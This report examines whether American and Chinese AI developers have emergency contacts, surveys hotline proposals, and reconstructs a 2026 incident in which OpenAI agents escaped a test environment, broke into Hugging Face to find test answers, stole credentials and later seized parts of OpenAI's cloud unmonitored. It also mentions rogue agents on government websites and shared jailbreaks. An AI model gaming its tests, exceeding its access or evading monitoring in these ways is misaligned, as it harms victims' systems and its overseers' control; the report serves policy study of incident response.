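# Emergency points of contact between American and Chinese AI companies

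## What a company emergency contact is, and what links American and Chinese AI firms today

An emergency point of contact is a named person or staffed desk that an organisation designates to receive and answer urgent messages from outside. Airlines and network operators routinely keep such desks. The idea for AI is that the leading developers in the United States and China would each name someone whom developers in the other country can reach directly, at any hour, when something goes dangerously wrong. The emergency might be the theft of a model, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running code or sending messages) acting outside its developer's control. In this report, a *company contact* is such a person or desk at an AI developer.

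As of early December 2026, no American or Chinese AI developer has publicly announced an emergency contact for developers in the other country. The firms are linked by two parallel sets of safety promises, unofficial talks between experts, and a Beijing organisation that visits American laboratories. The American firms also have their own group for exchanging warnings. Whether any of these counts as an emergency contact depends on how strictly the term is defined.

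### What the definition requires

Designating a contact means deciding beforehand who answers, who covers when that person is asleep, and how the people likely to call will learn the number. The definition also requires someone to answer. If staff don't open a mailbox for security reports until Monday morning, it can receive a message on Saturday night, but nobody will answer it until then.

Under this definition, someone with no authority beyond writing the message down and waking the right colleague still counts as a contact, although a better contact could do more. A one-way arrangement also counts, such as a Chinese developer giving an American one a phone number without getting one in return. The contact receives incident notifications, which are voluntary, factual messages that a dangerous event has happened or is under way.

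A leaders' hotline differs from a company emergency contact because it connects governments, and whoever speaks on it represents a state. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a similar government channel for AI incidents in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Suppose an engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, sees an American AI agent breaking into the company's servers. To use a government channel, she would have to convince an official in Beijing, who would have to reach one in Washington, who would then have to find the right team at the right company.

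American states and China also require AI companies to report some incidents to government. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body after an event that meets set criteria, and notes that it usually flows one way. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", and New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours. Chinese rules from 2023, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), require providers of generative AI to stop illegal output or misuse promptly and inform the authorities. A company can meet all of these duties without informing its foreign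 counterpart, and 72 hours is a long time to wait for a report if an agent is copying itself from server to server.

Routine exchange of safety research is harder to distinguish from an emergency contact. The Forum treats "information sharing" as ongoing and proactive, with companies pooling what they know before trouble arises rather than in response to a particular event. In practice, both may use the same channel, because a channel that nobody uses may not work in an emergency. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram's essay about a channel between governments, recommends keeping it "operationally warm" through regular non-emergency exchanges, and the advice seems just as good for companies. A channel that two firms use to trade research notes is an emergency contact only if someone has also agreed to answer it outside working hours.

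The remaining link is personal acquaintance, which is the hardest case for the definition. Suppose a researcher at an American developer and one at a Chinese developer met at a conference and have each other's phone numbers. The American firm's researcher calls his counterpart in Hangzhou at two in the morning, her time, and tells her that an agent running on her company's cloud is attacking his company's systems. He had a number to call and she answered, but that may not be enough to give the two firms the emergency contact they need.

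Two employees who know each other do not give their companies an emergency contact under this definition, because neither company has designated anyone. If he calls her, she does not know whether she may discuss the matter, and he may not know whether he was allowed to call. Nothing she says commits her company. If she has changed jobs, his firm has lost its contact and will not find out until it needs her. If he is on holiday, his colleagues do not have her number. The Forum says of information sharing in general that warnings fail to arrive where no one has the clear job of receiving them or acting on them.

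Still, a researcher who gets a call from an acquaintance at the other company knows his voice and has some reason to believe him, whereas an impostor could call an emergency desk with an invented emergency. For the first five minutes, the friendship may well be the better channel. The two researchers can also easily become company contacts if both employers write their names into their incident plans, add deputies, and tell them what they may say. People who object that the laboratories already know one another are therefore right that they don't need introductions, but the companies still need to make these arrangements.

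### The developers, and who can switch a model off

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini; and Meta. Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, Tencent and Zhipu. The gap between the two groups has narrowed. In July 2026, Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* described Moonshot as quickly catching up to Anthropic and OpenAI.

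In an emergency, whether a company publishes its model weights can matter more than its home country. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep private, and customers send requests over the internet. If something goes wrong with a closed model, its developer can block an account, withdraw a version or shut down the whole service. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

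Open AI models, whose weights are public, can be useful in a crisis. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts what Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 about an attack on his firm that summer. His team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to an open model from China. However, no company can terminate every copy of a model once its weights are public, which makes an emergency shutdown very difficult. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement in which Chinese and Western scientists recommended red lines that would trigger the immediate termination of an AI system "including all copies".

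American firms already use some of those copies. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service agent and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. If Airbnb runs the weights on machines it controls, then Airbnb, but not Alibaba, can stop a misbehaving agent.

An emergency call to Anthropic would therefore reach people who can cut off access to a model, while a call to Moonshot would often reach people who know the model better than anyone but control none of the copies in question. Moonshot can, however, cut off access to the models it sells through its own service. And if someone stole the weights of a closed model, its American developer would be in much the same position as a company that had released its weights.

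### The links that exist

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhipu, which the US Commerce Department later put on its Entity List of export-restricted organisations, was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at the summit. The organisers had approached other Chinese firms beforehand, so Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, does not interpret their absence as a lack of interest.

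The signatories promised to set limits on what their models may become capable of, and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. These promises concern each firm's own conduct. They do not require signatories to warn one another, and they do not establish emergency contacts between firms, including Zhipu and OpenAI, which both signed.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments, a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance that takes guidance from the ministry led the effort. Singer found the wording similar to that of the Seoul commitments, and identical in places. Both texts cover red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), openness about models' capabilities and limits, and internal structures for keeping models secure.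 The Chinese text has more on protecting data and critical infrastructure and includes a line on open-source projects, while the Seoul text has more on red lines.

Managers at DeepSeek and Anthropic have made similar promises in similar words, and the internal structures both firms promised would be an obvious place for an emergency contact if either wanted one. In January 2025, Singer hoped that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" while the two governments failed to agree. A list of phone numbers would have been an easy part of that to provide, but neither set of commitments, as Singer describes them, includes one.

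The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to a working network for sharing warnings, and all its members are American. The non-profit was founded in July 2023, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in frontier models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

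The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the November edition of its survey of AI companies' safety practices, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gave more detail, reporting that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards. It also announced a plan to try out sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum, but did not name any.

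For the six members, this arrangement may come close to an emergency contact. Firms that have agreed on what they may send one another presumably know whom to send it to, and the Forum advises institutions that receive incident reports to have designated staff. But the published terms focus more on preparation. Recipients may use what they learn to strengthen their incident response plans "in advance", and the Forum describes the response itself as mainly a job for the affected developer's own teams. A threat report about an attempted theft could be urgent, but the Forum has published nothing about a desk that takes such reports around the clock. DeepSeek and Alibaba would have no access to the arrangement unless the pilot with outside companies is extended to China.

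Newer industry bodies do not provide emergency contacts between American and Chinese firms. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reports that the three companies were planning a safety standards body in September 2026, and lists no Chinese partner. Firms from both countries do work together on technical standards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents, announced in October that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group had joined. Common standards help different companies' agents work together, but they do not give engineers at one company someone to call at another in an emergency.

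People from the two sides mostly meet in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere attended confidential talks on AI safety in Geneva in July and October 2023, according to a Financial Times report relayed by DailyAI. The Chinese delegates came from Tsinghua University and state-backed bodies. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu reportedly did not attend, so the American companies could not have exchanged emergency contacts with them there.

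The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that produced the 2023 statement on red lines, has similar participants. The major signatories listed by Wasil and Durgin are scientists, such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Some of them could probably find the right person at a Chinese or American laboratory within a day or so.

These talks do not turn into emergency lines by themselves, partly because participants have to limit what they disclose. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies subjects they can discuss without revealing how to build dangerous systems or how capable their own side's systems are, such as lessons from risk assessments, governance frameworks and methods for testing models. It adds that a developer might be wary of sending employees at all, in case they reveal what the company has achieved internally. An emergency call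 would be hard to keep within those limits, because a caller warning another firm about a runaway agent has to say roughly what the agent can do. Track II meetings can produce acquaintances like the two researchers above, and they may be a good place to argue for proper contacts, but nobody is on duty between meetings.

One Chinese body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, lists a phone number and an address. It launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes elsewhere. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, traced both the number and the address to Tsinghua University. The association is a coalition of research institutions, and the paper found that its main function is to represent China in international discussions. It might know whom to call at a Chinese developer,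 but it is not a developer itself, and a listed office number is no substitute for a line staffed at night.

The most direct recent contact inside an American laboratory came through Concordia AI, which SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile of its founder, describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Maxwell, citing Politico, says that American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow the development of advanced systems if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks.

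Those are questions about policy and intentions, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone discussed whom to call in an emergency. Concordia knows people on both sides and could perhaps pass a message along. But it trains no frontier model and cannot speak for a company that does, so the briefing gave OpenAI's staff an acquaintance in Beijing but not a contact at an AI company there.

The executives have mostly asked for something else. In September 2026, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China, but *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* (Capelouto, 2026) was about communication between the two nations. The following day, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the UN Security Council to support shared incident reporting and a global alert system. Roytburg's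 account of their appeals doesn't mention a line to a Chinese developer. Two heads of security may have exchanged numbers without telling anyone, but they would be in the same position as the two researchers from the conference unless their employers knew about it and had arranged for someone to answer.

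## Who has proposed emergency channels, and whom each would connect

Nearly all published plans for emergency calls about AI between the United States and China would connect the two governments. In these plans, companies supply information or advise the officials on the call. Only two ideas come close to a call between developers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) suggested that AI laboratories could share information about some incidents through people they already know. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves".

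### Calls between governments

Several plans respond to the fear that one country will mistake the other's AI accident for an attack. Shoker and colleagues wrote up a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held on confidence-building measures, which are steps that make rival states more predictable to one another. A hotline between capitals is the classic example. The participants thought that rival states could use one during a crisis to establish who or what had caused an escalation, and before a crisis to explain which acts they would not tolerate. These hotlines would connect states and build on their existing military lines.

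A year later Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a hotline for civilian as well as military AI, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. In his first scenario, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military tells the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. In the second, Beijing learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced AI that is gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing calls Washington, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together. Nobody in the scenario calls the laboratory, although its staff presumably have the best chance of switching the system off.

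Ruhl also wanted the two governments to notify each other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as a 1971 US-Soviet agreement provided for notice of planned missile launches. Companies would be involved because a government can announce a private training run only if the developer has told it about the run. When Ruhl wrote, an American executive order required developers to give the US government such notice.

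Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a dedicated military hotline. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the danger is that one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country interprets the response as an attack and retaliates. A government would have to send the message that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. If an American system set off a Chinese military alarm, Anthropic could tell Beijing that its own staff had ordered nothing, but not what the Pentagon had ordered.

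Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have worked out a civilian channel in more detail. Their logogram essay recommends keeping a channel ready through routine use. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include thieves spreading stolen model weights around the world, and a compromised AI system attacking critical infrastructure in several countries. The definition excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

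Officials would exchange factual, technical information, preferably on a standard template that the two sides could adapt from existing classifications of AI incidents. They would not use the channel to argue about blame, trade intelligence or debate AI governance. Other mechanisms would handle clearly hostile acts by either state. For example, officials could use the channel to report that a criminal gang had stolen a model, but not to accuse the other government of stealing it. Three tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. Elmgren and Koh base their approach on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

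Most of their guiding principles would keep the channel small and give the governments little to argue about. Only the two countries would take part. Sending a message would be voluntary and create no commitments, and neither side would gain an advantage. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt contacts between militaries. Both governments would formally recognise the channel and provide for its renewal, and they could expand it later.

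Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry as one possible pair of hosts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would give the State Department technical support. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, would do the same for the foreign ministry, or could lead the Chinese side itself. CAISI already has agreements with major American developers to evaluate their models before release, and the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of Chinese models, so both agencies probably know whom to contact at the companies. But even if the two technical agencies communicated directly, a warning from OpenAI to DeepSeek would have to pass through both.

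*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing body modelled on the forum in which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying incidents and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include industry representatives, technical officials and cybersecurity specialists. Employees of companies such as Google or Alibaba could therefore help write the notification procedure, but they would not necessarily be the contacts who receive notifications.

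Chinese experts have also mostly proposed channels between governments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggests starting with "designated AI emergency contact points between relevant agencies", which could grow into more formal crisis arrangements. Her term is almost the same as the one for company contacts, but her contact points would connect agencies. They would be used for major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events and large AI failures that affect critical infrastructure. She also proposes that the two sides notify each other of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

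Xiao would place the contact points in government agencies. She acknowledges an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist safety groups understand the frontier risks best, but governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. She recommends stronger government capacity and more systematic links between policymakers and technical experts. The gap could also be a reason for experts in the two countries to have their own emergency channel.

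*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an overview from May 2026, collects other views. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants the two countries to assess cross-border risks together, including loss of control over AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University calls for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning on a limited set of high-risk issues, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. She insists on reciprocity, and says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States defines alone. She would probably object to a contact list that let American firms call Chinese firms but not the reverse.

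Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure channel to Beijing in October 2026, modeled on the Cold War line to Moscow. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), the two countries would use it when a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either country's security. Other parts of her six-point framework cover companies. Independent auditors would examine advanced models before release, and the framework calls for reporting of serious failures, which would give officials information to pass on. The framework is a policy proposal and could bind AI developers only through further legislation or executive action.

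*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls for an "AI red phone" on which the two governments would share urgent safety concerns in real time. AI companies would join officials, scientists and safety organisations in a separate working group on slowing frontier development. The paper also proposes that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on that summer's attack on Hugging Face and let the Chinese side ask questions. The briefing is a fair example of what a useful message might contain, although it would come weeks after the attack.

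In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from the two countries' agencies meet regularly, "perhaps" with a promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. The analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as model theft, but MacCarthy and Schonander considered this too much to hope for in the next round of talks.

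The governments have since gone a little further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). A channel resulted, and the official statements about it in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention only the two countries.

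Some writers want companies to advise government officials. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the US government to work closely with frontier developers, partly so that its negotiators do not accidentally give away trade secrets. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, suggests a public call for comments, in which developers and others could say which safety efforts would work less well without the other country's government. Advising its own country's negotiators would not give a company a way to reach its counterpart in an emergency.

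### Reports from companies to governments

Before one government can warn another about a company's model, someone usually has to tell the first government. Some laws already require this. GCSP notes that California's SB 53 makes companies report "critical safety incidents", including thefts of model weights and events involving loss of control, which are close to the emergencies Elmgren and Koh have in mind. The Chinese rules that the Future of Life Institute lists for generative AI are mostly about content. Deepfake providers, for example, must remove illegal or harmful material, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration. A runaway agent that produces no illegal content might not fit such a rule very well, though other Chinese rules cover data security and cybersecurity.

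Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, so a government might hear of an incident late or misunderstand it. They would set up the channel anyway, because the domestic systems might take too long to mature.

Companies sometimes report incidents to foreign authorities as well. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission in 2026, after agents built on its models broke into Hugging Face and a separate swarm ran a German wiki for two months, according to TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (2026). Outside researchers discovered the wiki takeover, but no monitoring system caught either episode, and a duty to report helps only after someone notices an incident.

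Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked governments to act when they spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Amodei for a global alert system and Altman for fast, shared incident reporting. As Roytburg reports Amodei's proposal, countries would first make small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify one another's commitments, and then set up the alert system. As Roytburg describes the requests, neither man specified which events would set off an alert, what the alert would contain or what companies would have to do, though companies would presumably supply many of the reports. The alert system could take a long time if it has to wait for verification, but Anthropic could give DeepSeek a phone number before either is in place.

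### Calls between companies

Shoker and colleagues discuss incident sharing separately from hotlines, and it does involve laboratories talking to one another. They suggest that some sharing could rely on existing professional relationships between laboratories and be as simple as an informal meeting. They thought exchanges among many parties might need a coordinating body, perhaps like the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. Participants also proposed a database of security incidents, which might concentrate on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour.

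They left open which behaviours would count as an incident, why a company would take part, and how it could report accurately while protecting its intellectual property and its users' privacy. The paper suggests that a dangerous new capability might belong in a different category from large-scale misuse of a model, such as a disinformation campaign. For privacy, it points to methods from other industries, including anonymised data, non-disclosure agreements and trusted third parties.

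An informal meeting can help laboratories learn from a past incident, but it is not much use when one of them needs to reach another immediately. The "existing professional relationships" are also probably between Western firms, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face contributed to the paper and it lists no Chinese institutions.

Chen reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. According to one anonymous source, it had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to police themselves and share information that would help prevent such attacks. They would presumably share it when there was some sign of an attack involving AI. The report gives few other details and leaves open whether the laboratories would send the information to each other or to their governments. This is the closest thing to a public proposal for contacts between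 companies, and it rests on one unnamed person's account of an agenda that was still changing.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, has a more specific proposal. TNW, citing Nikkei, reports that he wants to monitor AI agents' activity in real time under a joint framework, and that he is promoting the idea on his own behalf, not the administration's. Such monitoring might have caught the agents on the German wiki sooner, but the people doing it would still need to know whom to contact.

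The Center for American Progress considered self-policing too weak, given how serious the recent incidents with rogue agents had been. This is a reasonable objection to replacing rules with self-policing, but a weaker one to a phone line between laboratories, which any set of rules could allow.

American firms have been using their own network, the Frontier Model Forum, partly to defend themselves against Chinese firms. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned to share information through the Forum about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a rival's output without permission. In an early case, in January 2025, Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek appeared to be extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. American firms can use the Forum to warn each other about a Chinese developer, but the developer cannot receive warnings through it.

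### The argument for a direct link

None of these proposals contains a full argument for an emergency line between an American and a Chinese developer, but parts of one appear across them. The full argument needs five premises.

1. **Some emergencies cross company lines.** Something that begins at one developer does harm at another, or involves a model that another developer made, and in some cases one firm is American and the other Chinese. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests, as Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, recounts. Both firms involved in that break-in were American, so the premise needs cases that cross the national border as well.

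2. **The other firm can act.** The company that receives the call can do something useful that the caller cannot. It might close an account, withdraw a model, or explain what the model is likely to try next.

3. **Official routes are slower or less expert.** A warning that travels through two governments arrives later, or loses technical detail on the way. Xiao's gap between expertise and authority supports the second possibility, as does Kimmel, a former American diplomat, who points out that frontier laboratories hold much of the key expertise.

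4. **Someone with authority will answer.** The person on duty can order the useful step, or can wake someone who can, while it still makes a difference.

5. **The firm will call, and the other firm will believe it.** The caller's managers and lawyers allow the call, and the recipient trusts it enough to act before checking everything.

If all five are true, company contacts could contain some emergencies that a government channel alone would handle too late or less well.

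The premises have to be true of the same emergency. If thieves steal a closed model's weights from an American developer and run them on Alibaba's cloud, the first two premises both look plausible, since Alibaba could shut down the machines. If a dangerous agent runs on downloaded copies of a Chinese open-weight model, the emergency crosses company lines just as clearly, but the Chinese developer may only be able to offer advice.

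Without the third premise, the others would support a government channel equally well. The third premise does not require governments to fail, and a company could call its counterpart and its own government at the same time. The argument also doesn't depend on most AI emergencies being like this, since a few might be enough to justify a line that is cheap to run. Elmgren and Koh list a voluntary channel between governments among the lowest-cost instruments, and a company that already has security staff on call at night might need little more than a list of names and some rules about what those people may say.

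An Alibaba engineer who sees an American AI agent breaking into her company's servers can get help from the agent's developer only if five conditions hold. The problem must cross from one company to another, which it already has. The developer must be able to find the account running the agent and cut it off sooner than officials in Beijing and Washington could arrange it. The person who answers the phone in San Francisco must have permission to suspend a paying customer, or know who does. The engineer's employer must let her call an American competitor, and the person she reaches must believe the call is real. If any condition fails, she has to defend the servers alone while she tries to find the right official in Beijing.

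## Which emergencies a call to the other company could help contain

Four kinds of AI emergency could give a developer in one country a reason to call a company in the other. A runaway agent may be using the other country's cloud computers or models. Someone may have stolen or leaked a model's weights. An AI system may be attacking a company without anyone having told it to. Or one developer may find a dangerous flaw in the other's model. In each case, a call can help contain the damage only if the emergency involves both companies and the person who answers controls something relevant, such as an account, a rented machine or a password.

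The best evidence on both points comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two companies have since published detailed accounts of who noticed what and when.

### What the two companies knew, and when

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) lists several warnings OpenAI had before anything happened to Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders found that something had taken administrator control of a piece of internal software. They took the software offline, and testing resumed two days later. To the people handling them, all of these looked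 like problems inside OpenAI, so they had no reason to call anyone else.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught them. Its staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials (passwords and access keys that let a program into a system). They also went to the police, before they knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The Reuters account relayed in Security Affairs' *Reuters* adds that someone alerted the FBI.

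Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. The company could not identify the model used, which might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

OpenAI was also unaware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face while they were doing it, according to Fortune (2026). The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that the people who spoke to Reuters, including a co-founder of Hugging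 Face, said the companies did not communicate until 20 July. They may not have counted OpenAI's earlier customer inquiry.

A monitoring alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate properly, though at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI therefore learned that it was the attacker from a call it had made to report leaked credentials. It told the public on 21 July.

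The evidence about these calls is weaker than the evidence about the break-in. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened but, according to Fortune, limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. The only evidence about the days when the companies were making contact comes from their own accounts and what a few people told Reuters.

### What an arranged contact would have changed

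A contact list would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were, so neither would have known whom to call.

Hugging Face could, however, have contacted every frontier developer, since there are perhaps a dozen. On 13 July it could have sent them all a short message giving the times of the attack and the outside accounts the agents had used, and asking whether the agents were theirs. Someone at OpenAI would then have had to search its test records. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company does not monitor by default. If the person on duty had only asked colleagues, they might well have said no in good faith. That would have been worse than not answering, because Hugging Face would have ruled out OpenAI.

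With a proper search, OpenAI might have learned of its role up to a week earlier. The agents had already left Hugging Face's systems by then, so learning earlier would mostly have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents still running in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Stopping the tests on the 14th or 15th would presumably have prevented this.

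The customer enquiry of 17 July looks like the most obvious missed chance, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence and were in touch about something else. Hugging Face had written the day before that it did not know which model was behind the attack, so either it had not yet found the OpenAI server's name in its records or it had not recognised it. An OpenAI engineer would have recognised the name at once. If the two security teams had agreed beforehand to compare technical traces whenever one of them reported a break-in, they might have found the match three days sooner.

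A contact might also have helped Hugging Face while the safeguards on closed models were blocking its analysis of the attack. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models (OpenAI, 2026). Someone with a direct number could have asked for this on the first day. Hugging Face might not have wanted it, because it was pleased that the open Chinese model it used instead, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, let it keep the stolen credentials on its own machines. Nobody needed to call Zhipu, because the model's weights were already public.

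### An attack that nobody ordered

In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, and concluded, "This would be an international crisis." He does not argue for this, but the timeline makes it plausible. For five days the public knew that an autonomous system had attacked an American company, but not whose it was. The intruder had stolen passwords, joined the company's private network and copied private code. A victim who sees that will suspect spies before suspecting a model of cheating on a test.

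This is the emergency for which a call to the developer seems most valuable, because the developer has information that nobody else can get. Hugging Face's investigators eventually inferred that the agents were after test solutions, but OpenAI could look up the task it had given them. A developer in its position can tell the victim that the attack was unintended, what the agents were looking for, which data they took and whether they are still running. If the agents belong to somebody else, the developer can correct a false accusation before it spreads. The call wouldn't repair the victim's servers, but it might prevent an engineering accident from causing a diplomatic dispute.

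The call is useless if the developer does not know what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI did not for at least a week. It can also do harm if either side is too sure of itself. Hugging Face had to revise its account on 30 July. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents had launched their attack from a program that an unknown outsider had put online as CyberGym, a name taken from a set of cybersecurity tests. Anyone relying on that name would have called the wrong people. Attribution was still uncertain in September, when the research lab Transluce found more rogue agents on American government websites. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that some of that activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". A sensible first message would therefore describe what the caller has seen without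 assigning blame.

The technical part of this should carry over to a Chinese counterpart. Server names and stolen passwords match the same way whether the victim is in New York or Hangzhou, and a request to revoke a password would be just as surprising.

The circumstances were unusually favorable, however. OpenAI was already a customer of Hugging Face, and both companies are under the jurisdiction of the same national police. OpenAI's responders had an ordinary reason to get in touch and presumably little fear of doing so. If they had found passwords belonging to Alibaba instead, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to write to a Chinese competitor at all. If it had decided not to, the two companies would never have discovered that they were investigating the same incident. Alibaba would have reported the attack to the Chinese police and drawn its own conclusions.

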